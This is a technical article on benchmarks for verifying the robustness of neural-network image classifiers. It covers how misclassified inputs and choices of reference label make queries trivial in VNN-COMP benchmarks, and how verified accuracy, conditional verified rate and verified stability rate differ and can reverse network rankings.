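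Prediction labels are easier to find in definitions. Liu and colleagues, Yan and Weng, De Palma and colleagues and the DNNV README define robustness relative to the network's own output. The first three need this definition because they deal with inputs at run time or with explanations of the network's output. König and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed evaluation protocol, so a definition at the start of a paper is not good evidence of what its benchmark files contain.

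## Using the dataset label and discarding misclassified inputs

When the dataset label is the reference, a misclassified centre input is a counterexample to its own query, and most builders of image benchmarks discard such inputs. Discarding them makes sense for comparing verifiers but not for measuring how good a network is.

### Why the query is trivial

If the network predicts class k ≠ y for an input x with dataset label y, then f_k(x) > f_y(x), so the query with reference label y already fails at x′ = x.

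This argument holds at every radius ε, because the ball always contains x. The query is therefore always false, and a better verifier or a longer timeout cannot change that. For a correctly classified input, the query is true at ε = 0, where the ball contains only x, and the verifier has to find out whether it is still true at the chosen radius. In the example network, the queries for the two misclassified stop signs, v and w, are false even at ε = 0, however stable the network's wrong answers are.

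One misclassified image can thus make several queries trivial. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign benchmark whose builders drew three random test images for each of three networks and wrote a query for each image at five radii, for 45 queries in total. The networks' accuracies are 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54%, and the description mentions no check that they classify the chosen images correctly. If the builders used dataset labels without such a check, the chance that at least one of the nine images is misclassified is about 58%. Each misclassified image would make five of the 45 queries trivial.

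The argument requires the set of allowed inputs to contain the centre input, which balls always do but some other sets may not. In the contest's distribution-shift benchmark, a generative model produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the set is centred on an average amount of shear instead of on the original image. A classifier could misclassify the original and still classify every sheared version correctly, or the other way round. To remove trivial queries from such a benchmark, its builder should run the network on an image from the set itself.

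### What trivial queries do to a comparison

Under the 2025 and 2026 contest rules, a correct counterexample earns 10 points, as much as the hardest proof. A misclassified centre input is also a safe counterexample to report, because the centre of a ball always satisfies the file's bounds. Since 2026 the organisers have allowed no numerical tolerance on those bounds.

Every working tool collects these points, so they shrink the differences between tools. The contest divides each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiplies by 100. Suppose a builder took 200 random TinyImageNet images, used dataset labels, and discarded nothing. The TinyImageNet network described earlier classifies 35.04% of images correctly, so about 130 of the queries would be trivial. If one tool solves all of the other 70 and another solves half of them, they earn 2,000 and 1,650 points, and the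 weaker tool scores 82.5. Without the trivial queries, it would score 50.

Trivial queries also take up time that harder ones could use. A benchmark's timeouts may total at most six hours, and each query counts for its full timeout even if the tools finish sooner. At the TinyImageNet benchmark's limit of 100 seconds per query, the 130 trivial queries would take up 3.6 of those hours.

The scoring rules of the 2021 contest gave some protection against this. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that a counterexample earned only one point if random tests or a simple attack could also find one. The fastest tool got two bonus points, and all runtimes below a second counted as equal, so every tool that answered a trivial query within that time could earn three points, compared with 12 for the fastest proof.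 Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that the 2022 contest stopped giving fewer points for easy counterexamples and awarded 10 points for every correct result. Benchmark builders were then responsible for keeping trivial queries out.

The 2026 results suggest that tools differ much less in how many counterexamples they find than in how many proofs they find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack and then tries two fast methods of bounding the network's outputs. On the main set of benchmarks, it found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182), but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). These counts cover all kinds of properties, not just robustness, but adding queries that the simplest attack can solve would make the contest less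 informative.

A few trivial queries may be worth keeping as a test of the software. Agate, a new entry in 2026, had a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. It finished with 955 incorrect results, at a penalty of 150 points each, and an overall score of zero. Running it on a single misclassified image and checking the reported counterexample could have exposed the bug. But such queries are a weak test of soundness. Many tools look for counterexamples before attempting a proof, so the code that constructs proofs, where a soundness bug is most likely to matter, would never run.

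### When misclassified inputs must stay

If the aim is to measure a network, a misclassified image is a real failure and has to count as one. Konstantin Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in 2026, draws on six networks trained to be easy to verify. For each of them, α,β-CROWN attempted the queries for 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, tested at ε = 2/255, had the following results:

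| Outcome | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified and proved robust | 66.04% |
| Correctly classified, but the verifier ran out of time | 6.58% |
| Correctly classified, but with a counterexample in the ball | 10.92% |
| Misclassified before any perturbation | 16.46% |

Ladner and colleagues give the first two figures and the network's accuracy, 83.54%, from which the other two follow. This network fails most often through plain misclassification. Leaving out the misclassified images would hide this and raise the reported rate by shrinking the denominator.

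What to do with misclassified inputs therefore depends on both the label and the purpose:

| Purpose | Reference label from the dataset | Reference label from the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing verifiers | Discard them, because every tool solves their queries at once | Keep them |
| Measuring how often the network is right throughout the ball | Keep them and count each as a failure, without running a verifier | Keep them and count each as a failure, even if the verifier proves stability |
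| Measuring how often the prediction is stable | This label is unsuitable, because a stable error yields a counterexample | Keep them |

Only one of the six combinations calls for discarding inputs, and it is the one that contest benchmarks use most. Discarding inputs suits contests, but it can do harm when researchers carry the practice over to evaluating networks.

### After discarding, the two labels give the same queries

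The dataset label and the network's prediction are the same for every correctly classified input, so the choice between them matters only for the misclassified inputs, which the filter removes. In the example network, the filter removes v and w and keeps u, whose reference label is class 0 either way.

If a benchmark's description says that its builders kept only correctly classified images, readers don't need to find out whether the labels came from the dataset or the network, because the two agree on every remaining image. The description of cifar10_resnet, a 2021 benchmark, says that the logit of the "ground-truth label" must exceed the other nine. Its builders also required correct classification, so using the network's predictions would have produced the same queries.

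The equivalence holds only if the filter used the same network that the verifier will analyse, which may not be true when a benchmark reuses one file for several networks. The CORA benchmark in the 2026 contest has nine networks, 60 specification files and 180 queries. These numbers are consistent with 20 images from each of three datasets, with each file used for the three networks trained on that dataset. A file can hold only one reference label. If the three networks classify an image differently, the query is trivial for at least one of them, whether the label came from the dataset or from one of the networks. Ladner and colleagues mention no rule for such cases.

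Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shares files without this problem. It takes an existing query and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The rewritten network classifies every image as the original did, so an image that passed the original filter would also pass a new one.

### How the 2021 contest selected its images

Bak and colleagues describe seven image-classification benchmarks, and all seven exclude misclassified images. The rules differ in other ways:

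| Benchmark | Dataset and networks | Radius | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar2020 (unscored) | CIFAR-10, 3 networks | 2/255 or 8/255, depending on the network | Take the first 100 test images and reject each network's errors |
| eran | MNIST, 2 networks | 0.015 or 0.012, depending on the network | Draw random images until there are 36 correct ones per network |
| mnistfc | MNIST, 3 networks | 0.03 and 0.05 | Draw 15 correctly classified images |
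| verivital | MNIST, 2 networks | 0.02 and 0.04, or 0.004, depending on the network | Draw 20 correctly classified images |
| oval21 | CIFAR-10, 3 networks | Chosen for each image, up to 16/255 | Draw 10 correctly classified images per network |
| cifar10_resnet | CIFAR-10, 2 networks | 2/255 or 1/255, depending on the network | Draw 48 images for one network and 24 for the other, all correctly classified and able to withstand an attack |
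| marabou-cifar10 | CIFAR-10, 3 networks | 0.012 and 0.024 | Draw correctly classified images and choose one wrong class for each |

The cifar2020 rule preserves some information about accuracy. It is known to start from 100 images, so if 60 queries remain for a network, that network misclassified 40 images. The eran rule instead fixes the final number of queries at 36. A network with 98% accuracy needs about 37 draws to get 36 correctly classified images, and one with 48% accuracy needs about 75. Unless the builder also reports the number of draws, readers can't tell from the benchmark that one network is much less accurate.

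An accuracy of 48% is realistic for this example. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reused 100 CIFAR-10 images selected by the team behind the verifier ERAN, and found that the network under test classified only 48 of them correctly before any attack. The paper still used the network because its purpose was to compare two verification methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still uses a fixed number of correct images, taking the first 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of perturbation. In its test with sheared images, the verifier certified 76 of the 100 at the smallest perturbation size and 4 when the size doubled. The 76% is a share of correctly classified images, not of the whole test set.

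### Separate or shared image sets

The benchmarks cifar2020, eran and oval21 discard misclassified images separately for each network, so two networks may be tested on different images. This is harmless when comparing verifiers, which all receive the same queries, but it is a problem when comparing networks, because a weak network is tested only on images that are easy for it.

The alternative is a shared set of images that all the networks classify correctly. Every network is then tested on the same images, but the set can become small. The three networks in marabou-cifar10 have accuracies of 63.14%, 70.21% and 74.16%. The images that all three classify correctly can make up at most 63.14% of the test set, if the better networks are right wherever the weakest one is. The share falls to 7.51% if no two networks misclassify the same image. Networks trained on the same data usually misclassify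 many of the same images, so the true share is probably much closer to the upper limit. Even then, the set would exclude images that the strongest network classifies correctly but the weakest does not, and adding a fourth network could shrink it further.

The description of mnistfc suggests that its three networks share one set of images. Its builders drew 15 images and wrote queries "for each network and image", which makes 90 queries with three networks and two radii. Bak and colleagues don't say whether all three networks had to classify the 15 images correctly. If the builders checked only one network, each image that another network misclassified would produce two trivial queries for that network, one for each radius.

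Testing every network on the same random sample, without discarding any inputs, avoids both problems as long as each network's misclassifications count as failures. This adds no verification time, because the verifier doesn't need to run on images the network already misclassifies.

### Targeted queries

The triviality argument applies to *untargeted* queries, in which the reference label must score higher than every other class. A *targeted* query specifies one wrong class, the target t, and tests only whether a perturbation can make the network mistake the image for that class. In marabou-cifar10, the target is the correct label plus one, modulo 10, so an image of class 9 has target 0. Brix and colleagues use "target class" differently, to mean the reference label of an untargeted query, which is the class the network should predict.

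A misclassified input need not violate a targeted query. If the network predicts the target itself, the centre input is a counterexample, as before. If it predicts some third class, the verdict depends on how the builder turned the query into a formula. There are two natural ways to do this:

- The target never wins. At every x′ in the ball, some other class has a higher logit than t.
- The label always beats the target. At every x′ in the ball, f_y(x′) > f_t(x′).

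In the example network, an input with label 2 has target 0 by the same rule, modulo 3. A VNN-LIB file contains the negation of the property, so the final assertion for "the target never wins" is

```
(assert (and (>= Y[0] Y[1])
             (>= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

and the one for "the label always beats the target" is

```
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[2]))
```

The network classifies the stop sign v = (0.2, 0.8) and another stop sign, z = (0.6, 0.9), as speed limit signs. The target for both is class 0, "give way".

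| Input | Ranges of the logits of classes 0, 1, 2 (ε = 0.1) | The target never wins | The label always beats the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 to 0.6, 1.4 to 1.8, 1.0 | Proved | Proved |
| z = (0.6, 0.9) | 1.0 to 1.4, 1.6 to 2.0, 1.0 | Proved | Counterexample, z itself |

At z, the logits are 1.2, 1.8 and 1.0. "Give way" scores higher than "stop", which violates the formula that compares only those two classes. But "speed limit" scores higher than both throughout the ball, so the network never outputs "give way". For v, both formulas hold. A verifier would prove that no small perturbation makes the network classify this stop sign as "give way". This is true but gives little assurance, because the network classifies the sign as a speed limit.

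Bak and colleagues describe the marabou-cifar10 property as the network not misclassifying an image "as a given adversarial label". This wording fits the formula in which the target label never gets the highest score, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark uses that formula. Anyone who relies on the benchmark can check the last assertion in its files. If the assertion joins nine inequalities with "and", one for each other class, a violation requires the target to have the highest score, whereas a single inequality only requires it to score at least as high as the correct class.

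This difference remains after misclassified images are discarded. For a correctly classified image, the centre of the ball violates neither formula, but elsewhere in the ball a third class may score highest while the target scores above the correct label. Such a point is a counterexample to the formula that the label always scores above the target, but not to the formula that the target never ranks first. Proving the first formula also proves the second, but not vice versa.

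The correctness filter in marabou-cifar10 also removes far more than the trivial queries. The smallest of its networks misclassifies 36.86% of the test images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network would predict the target for only about 4.1% of the images. The other misclassified images would have given nontrivial queries, at least if the target has to score higher than every other class. The reason for discarding them must be that a proof about a wrong answer is of little interest, or that discarding errors is customary.

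*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), which adds a new search method to the verifier Marabou, does not mention excluding misclassified images. It runs 90 targeted queries per network, each with a random MNIST or CIFAR-10 test image and a target chosen at random from the incorrect labels. If misclassified images are included, each has a one-in-nine chance of getting its own predicted class as the target, which makes the query trivial. A network with 70% accuracy would have about three such queries. These could hardly affect the paper's main comparison, in which its best single-threaded configuration solved 730 of 990 queries and the better of two ERAN configurations solved 663.

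*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also takes its target from the network, using the class with the second-highest score at the centre input. This is sensible for a correctly classified image, because the runner-up is often the easiest class to reach. For a misclassified image, the runner-up may be the correct class, as it is for both v and w in the example network, where "stop" comes second to "speed limit". The verifier would then try to prove that no perturbation corrects the error, and would report a correctly classified input as a counterexample.

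Targeted queries can also be combined to answer an untargeted one. The algorithm in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) sorts the wrong labels by how likely an adversarial example is to reach them and calls a verifier for each in turn. It stops as soon as the verifier returns a real counterexample. If the verifier can't decide about a label, the algorithm records this and moves on, and it reports robustness only if it has a proof for every wrong label. For a misclassified input, any sensible ordering would put the predicted class first. The first call would then end the search, even if some of the later queries might have been hard.

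### Filtering by difficulty

Discarding misclassified images takes one run of the network per image, and the result does not depend on the radius or the verifier. Many benchmark builders also discard queries they consider too easy, and this filter depends on both. Two benchmarks from the 2025 contest, described by Kaulen and colleagues, show how much such filters can differ.

The ViT benchmark uses two small vision transformers and CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255. Its builders attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which lowers the margin step by step and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the ball. They ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points and removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample. They also removed every image that a fast bounding method similar to CROWN could prove robust, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

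The CIFAR-100 benchmark removes only images easy enough for the basic version of CROWN to verify. Its builders kept some queries with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound verifiers. The ViT benchmark has almost no such queries, so a faulty verifier that claimed a proof for every query would rarely be contradicted by a counterexample. Its builders warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

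Neither description mentions misclassified images, although the two ViT networks have accuracies of only 59.78% and 62.21%. If the attack uses dataset labels, it succeeds when it finds an input that the network does not assign to the dataset label. A misclassified image meets this condition without any perturbation, so the attack filter would treat it as successfully attacked and remove it. This would remove about 40% of the test images for one network and 38% for the other.

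Starting the attack at a random point makes little difference. For the misclassified input w = (0.2, 0.52), the attack might start at (0.2, 0.45), which the network correctly classifies as "stop". The attack lowers the margin of "stop" by raising b, so its next steps cross the border back into "speed limit" and it succeeds.

The figures for cifar10_resnet show how much of an attack filter's work can consist of removing plain errors. Bak and colleagues report each network's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy under the same kind of attack that they used for the selection, 100 steps with five restarts:

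| Network and radius | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Removed because misclassified | Removed because of the attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B, ε = 2/255 | 69.25% | 54.82% | 30.75% | 14.43% |
| ResNet-4B, ε = 1/255 | 77.20% | 69.75% | 22.80% | 7.45% |

The network misclassified between two thirds and three quarters of the removed images before any attack. In this case the builders stated the correctness requirement separately, although the attack would have removed the misclassified images anyway.

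If the same attack used the network's prediction as the label, it would remove w, whose prediction changes nearby, but keep v, whose wrong prediction is stable. The statement that the builders removed images with adversarial examples is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which label the attack used. Filtering with dataset labels leaves only correctly classified images, while filtering with predictions may also leave stable errors, unless a second filter removes these as easy proofs.

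The CIFAR-100 benchmark has no attack filter that could have removed misclassified images unnoticed. If its builders had kept these images and used dataset labels, the share of queries with counterexamples would be at least the network's error rate, since removing easy proofs can only increase that share. A share of 18% would then require at least 82% accuracy on 100 classes, far above what the ViT networks achieve on ten. More likely, the builders discarded misclassified images first, as Müller and colleagues say they did for the 2022 version.

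In oval21, the builders adjusted the difficulty through the radius instead of removing images. For each image, one binary search finds the largest ε at which an attack still fails, and another finds the smallest ε at which a standard bounding method fails to prove robustness. The builders set the radius two thirds of the way from the smaller of these values to the larger, where neither the attack nor the bounding method is likely to settle the query. This works only for correctly classified images. When a misclassified image is paired with its dataset label, the attack succeeds and the proof fails at every radius, so both searches return zero.

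Challenging Certified Training selects queries by runtime. Kaulen sorted the 10,000 queries for each network into four groups by how long α,β-CROWN took: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, or timed out. He drew two queries from each of the two faster groups and three from each of the two slower ones, for ten per network and 60 in total. Ladner and colleagues do not mention filtering out misclassified images. If the queries used dataset labels, those images would all be in the fastest group, because the verifier needs to run the network only once to answer their queries.

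The networks' accuracies give a rough estimate of how many trivial queries this could produce. One of the two TinyImageNet networks misclassifies 58.79% of the test set. Its fastest group contains all of these misclassified images and only some of the others, so they make up at least 58.79% of that group. The same reasoning for all six networks, with two draws from each fastest group, gives an expected total of at least 4.7 trivial queries out of 60. There are none if Kaulen used predictions as labels or removed the misclassified images before sampling, which can only be checked in the benchmark's files.

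## Calculating and comparing robustness rates under each choice

A benchmark for verifiers can leave out misclassified inputs, but a robustness rate for a network needs a rule for counting them. The three rates in use differ only in that rule, and switching from one to another can reverse the ranking of two networks.

### Four groups and three rates

Suppose that a network, A, classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. A verifier attempts one query per input, with the network's own prediction as the reference label, and proves stability for 650 inputs. Each input then belongs to one of four groups:

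| | Proved stable | Not proved stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | a = 630 | b = 270 | 900 |
| Misclassified | c = 20 | d = 80 | 100 |

The second column combines inputs that have a counterexample with inputs that the verifier could not decide. With N for the total number of inputs, the rates are:

- Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly: (a + b) / N = 90%
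- Verified accuracy, the share of all inputs with a proof of robust correctness: a / N = 63%
- Conditional verified rate, the share of correctly classified inputs with a proof: a / (a + b) = 70%
- Verified stability rate, the share of all inputs with a proof of stability, right or wrong: (a + c) / N = 65%

Multiplying clean accuracy by the conditional verified rate cancels the number of correct inputs:

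(a + b)/N × a/(a + b) = a/N

Verified accuracy is therefore clean accuracy times the conditional verified rate, or 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 for A. Anyone who knows the clean accuracy can convert one rate into the other. For example, the CIFAR-10 network from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark had a verified accuracy of 66.04% and a clean accuracy of 83.54%. Its conditional verified rate was thus 79.1%, and an author could report either rate from the same proofs.

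The verified stability rate doesn't follow from the others, because they don't depend on c. Let w be the share of misclassified inputs that the verifier proves stable. Then

verified stability rate = verified accuracy + (1 − clean accuracy) × w

For A, w is 0.2, so the stability rate is 0.63 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.65, or 65%. Since w can be anything from 0 to 1, the clean and verified accuracies alone only narrow the stability rate to a range, here 63% to 73%.

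The choice of reference label determines which of these counts a verifier supplies. With dataset labels, the verifier returns 630 proofs, and c remains unknown because all 100 misclassified inputs produce counterexamples. With prediction labels, it returns 650 proofs, and the researcher has to compare the predictions with the dataset labels to find the 20 proofs for misclassified inputs. This comparison takes no verifier time, so results from prediction labels are enough to compute all three rates.

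Verified accuracy and the conditional rate rank verifiers identically on a single network, because clean accuracy is the same for every verifier. The choice of rate can affect comparisons between different networks.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same answer, like the one in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that always outputs "dog". On a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy is 10% and its stability rate is 100%. Its conditional verified rate is also 100%, because its output never changes on the inputs it classifies correctly. Of the three robustness rates, only the verified accuracy, 10%, reflects how poor the classifier is.

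### What the literature calls these rates

Most work on provable robustness reports verified accuracy, under various names. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call it certified accuracy. Their method turns an ordinary network into a "smoothed" classifier, which returns the class that the network gives most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the input. If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and every other class has at most p_B, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same at every distance below

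R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The formula doesn't use the dataset label, so it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within distance R. An input counts towards certified accuracy at radius r if its prediction matches the dataset label and R is at least r.

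On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with a clean accuracy of 67% had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, and another with a clean accuracy of 44% had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.0. Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy gives conditional rates of 73% and 27%. The robustness guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty because the method estimates p_A and p_B by sampling.

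Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use the term verified-robust accuracy for the share of points that are "both correctly classified and certified as robust". *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the same measure. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call it certified robust accuracy.

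In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use "robustness" to mean stability, and call a classifier *astute* at a labelled input (x, y) if robust correctness holds there. The classifier's astuteness, which they also call robust accuracy, is the probability that it is astute at a randomly drawn labelled input. Astuteness doesn't depend on whether it can be proved. Apart from sampling error, verified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and the share of inputs that remain correct under an attack is an upper bound.

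Other definitions are more ambiguous. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of the validation set for which a verifier proves robustness, without mentioning correct predictions. Taken literally, this could be the stability rate. But the paper also states that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, is never lower than certified accuracy. If AutoAttack uses dataset labels, it succeeds on every misclassified input, so the inequality is guaranteed only if stable errors don't count as certified. The definition therefore probably refers to verified accuracy.

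Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a verifier certifies. Their formula sets the label to the network's highest-scoring class, which they later call the true class, so it calculates the verified stability rate. This rate may be close to the verified accuracy in their experiments, which use MNIST. For one network, their method certified 88% of inputs at ε = 0.1 and an attack succeeded on 10%. If the attack used dataset labels, the network misclassified at most 10% of the inputs, so its verified accuracy is at least 78%.

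The word "conditional" is ambiguous too. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) defines conditional certified accuracy as the share of certified predictions that are correct, where correct means within 10 degrees of the true value. This is a / (a + c), or 630/650 = 96.9% for network A. The conditional verified rate is instead a / (a + b). Conditional certified accuracy indicates how far to trust a certified prediction, but not how often the system certifies one. In the paper's comparison, one baseline had a certified accuracy of 2% over all inputs, although nearly 100% of its certified predictions were correct.

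Finally, Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, first define robust accuracy over all inputs, but leave out misclassified images when they report their results. "Robust accuracy" alone therefore has at least three meanings:

| Term | Used by | Inputs it counts | Out of | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | Cohen and colleagues | Correct and certified | All inputs | Verified accuracy |
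| Verified-robust accuracy | Leino and colleagues | Correct and certified | All inputs | Verified accuracy |
| Astuteness or robust accuracy | Yang and colleagues | Correct throughout the ball, with or without a proof | All inputs | What verified accuracy bounds from below |
| Robust accuracy | Bosman and colleagues, in their results | Correct and proved | Correct inputs | Conditional verified rate |
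| Robust accuracy | Maleki and colleagues | Proved stable | All inputs | Verified stability rate |
| Conditional certified accuracy | *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* | Correct and certified | Certified inputs | None of the three rates |

### Natural error and boundary error

The same arithmetic underlies TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. They start from the robust error, which is the share of inputs for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the ball. Some of these inputs are wrong at the centre already, and their share is the *natural error*. The rest are right at the centre but wrong elsewhere in the ball, so they must lie close to a decision boundary, and their share is the *boundary error*. No input belongs to both groups, which gives

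robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy, and robust error is one minus astuteness. For network A, the natural error is 10%. The boundary error is at most 27%, because some of the 270 unproved inputs may be robust. Adding the two gives a robust error of at most 37%, which is one minus the verified accuracy. Stable and unstable errors both count as natural error, so c does not affect how robust error divides into natural and boundary error.

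Leino and colleagues describe TRADES as balancing correct predictions and robust predictions as separate goals, and they adapt it to their own networks. Their training loss for an input x with label y is

L(x, y) = L_CE(f(x), y) + λ × D_KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x))

L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers. f̄ is a copy of f with one extra output, which scores highest unless f's top class leads by enough at x to guarantee the same prediction everywhere within ε. D_KL measures how much the outputs of f and f̄ differ, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Training therefore uses both references, the dataset label in L_CE and the network's own prediction in the robustness penalty.

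The robustness penalty also applies to misclassified inputs, although the boundary error doesn't include them. It shrinks when a wrong answer becomes more stable, and only the other penalty discourages that answer. Such training could raise the verified stability rate by more than it raises verified accuracy. Checking this would require counting the stable errors separately.

### How two networks can change places

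Let a second network, B, have a lower clean accuracy than A but a higher share of proofs among its correct answers:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and proved stable | 630 | 560 |
| Correct, not proved stable | 270 | 140 |
| Misclassified but proved stable | 20 | 120 |
| Misclassified, not proved stable | 80 | 180 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Verified accuracy | **63%** | 56% |
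| Conditional verified rate | 70% | **80%** |
| Verified stability rate | 65% | **68%** |

A leads on verified accuracy, so it is the better network for someone who needs right answers. B leads on the other two rates, but its lead on stability comes entirely from its mistakes. It has 70 fewer correct predictions proved stable than A and 100 more incorrect ones. If the inputs were road signs, B would provably keep misreading 120 of them under small disturbances.

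B has the higher conditional rate because a larger share of its correct predictions can be proved robust, but it makes fewer correct predictions than A. In general, the network with the higher conditional rate has the lower verified accuracy whenever its conditional rate exceeds its rival's by a smaller factor than its rival's clean accuracy exceeds its own. Here the factors are 80/70 = 1.14 for the conditional rate and 90/70 = 1.29 for clean accuracy. B would need a conditional rate of 90% to match A's verified accuracy.

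Published results contain the same reversal. Leino and colleagues compared their method, GloRo, with two earlier training methods, BCP and KW, on CIFAR-10 with an l2 radius of 36/255. They reported the clean and verified accuracies below, from which the last two columns follow:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Conditional verified rate | Possible verified stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
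| GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 75.8% | 58.4% to 81.4% |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 78.1% | 51.3% to 85.6% |
| KW | 60.1% | 50.9% | 84.7% | 50.9% to 90.8% |

The conditional rate reverses the ranking. GloRo has 11.3 percentage points more correct answers than BCP and 7.1 points more proved ones. The ratio of these gains is about 63%, below BCP's conditional rate of 78.1%, so GloRo's conditional rate is lower even though it has more correct answers and more proofs. On TinyImageNet, GloRo also leads BCP on verified accuracy (22.4% to 20.1%) but trails it on the conditional rate (63.1% to 69.8%).

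A training method that made a network misclassify its hardest images could raise the conditional rate without proving robustness for any more images. This is a good reason to rank training methods by verified accuracy, as Leino and colleagues do. The ranges in the last column overlap, so the published figures don't determine which network has the highest stability rate.

### Recalculating figures from VNN-COMP 2022

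The organisers' report on the 2022 contest (Müller and colleagues) gives clean and verified accuracy side by side for five networks from the Large ResNets benchmark, four for CIFAR-100 and one for TinyImageNet, all with ε = 1/255. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Comparisons across the two datasets need some care because TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Verified accuracy | Conditional verified rate | Possible verified stability rate |
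|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-ResNet-small | 51.61% | 37.92% | 20.14% | 39.0% | 20.14% to 68.53% |
| CIFAR100-ResNet-medium | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% | 53.3% | 29.08% to 74.51% |
| CIFAR100-ResNet-large | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% | 56.1% | 29.89% to 76.65% |
| CIFAR100-ResNet-super | 53.95% | 38.83% | 27.53% | 51.0% | 27.53% to 73.58% |
| TinyImageNet-ResNet-medium | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% | 38.6% | 13.51% to 78.47% |

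The small CIFAR-100 network's verified accuracy is about one and a half times that of the TinyImageNet network, but their conditional rates are almost equal, at 39.0% and 38.6%. Nearly all of the gap in verified accuracy therefore comes from misclassification. The conditional rates alone don't show that the CIFAR-100 network classifies about half of its inputs correctly and the TinyImageNet network about a third.

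The verified stability rate of the TinyImageNet network could be anywhere from 13.51% to 78.47%. The lower figure applies if the verifier can prove none of the wrong predictions stable, and the upper figure if it can prove all of them, which would add the whole error rate of 64.96%. The network could therefore have the highest stability rate of the five despite having the lowest verified accuracy, but this is unlikely. If the verifier proved wrong predictions stable as often as right ones, the stability rate would equal the conditional rate, 38.6%. Misclassified inputs usually have smaller robustness radii than correctly classified ones, so the true rate probably lies between 13.51% and 38.6%. Finding it would require running the verifier on every image, 2.9 times as many as the network classifies correctly.

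The verified accuracies come from the basic version of CROWN, a fast bounding method that Müller and colleagues describe as a simple baseline, and not from a tool in the contest. They say as much about CROWN as about the networks. For TinyImageNet, the test images divide as follows:

- 64.96% are misclassified, which is the natural error.
- 13.19% are correct but fall to the attack.
- 8.34% are correct and neither the attack nor CROWN settles them.
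- 13.51% are correct and proved robust.

The TinyImageNet network's boundary error is therefore between 13.19% and 21.53%. The small CIFAR-100 network has a larger undecided share, 17.78%, and a boundary error between 13.69% and 31.47%. A stronger verifier could separate the two networks' conditional rates considerably, since the upper bounds from the attack results are 62.4% for the TinyImageNet network and 73.5% for the CIFAR-100 network.

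The contest's benchmark draws its images only from the undecided group, so a tool's success rate on it is not a verified accuracy. If a tool proved half of the TinyImageNet queries, we would estimate that it could prove half of the undecided 8.34% of images, or 4.17%. Adding the 13.51% that CROWN can already prove gives an estimated verified accuracy of 17.68%. This estimate would be rough, because the benchmark has only 24 TinyImageNet images.

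### Twelve networks with different sets of images

A rate at one radius can also hide how much perturbation each input tolerates. Bosman and colleagues therefore measured the *critical ε* of each image, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps giving the correct class. They studied 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training and searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for each image. They ran two verification queries at a time because the result of the faster one could make the slower one unnecessary.

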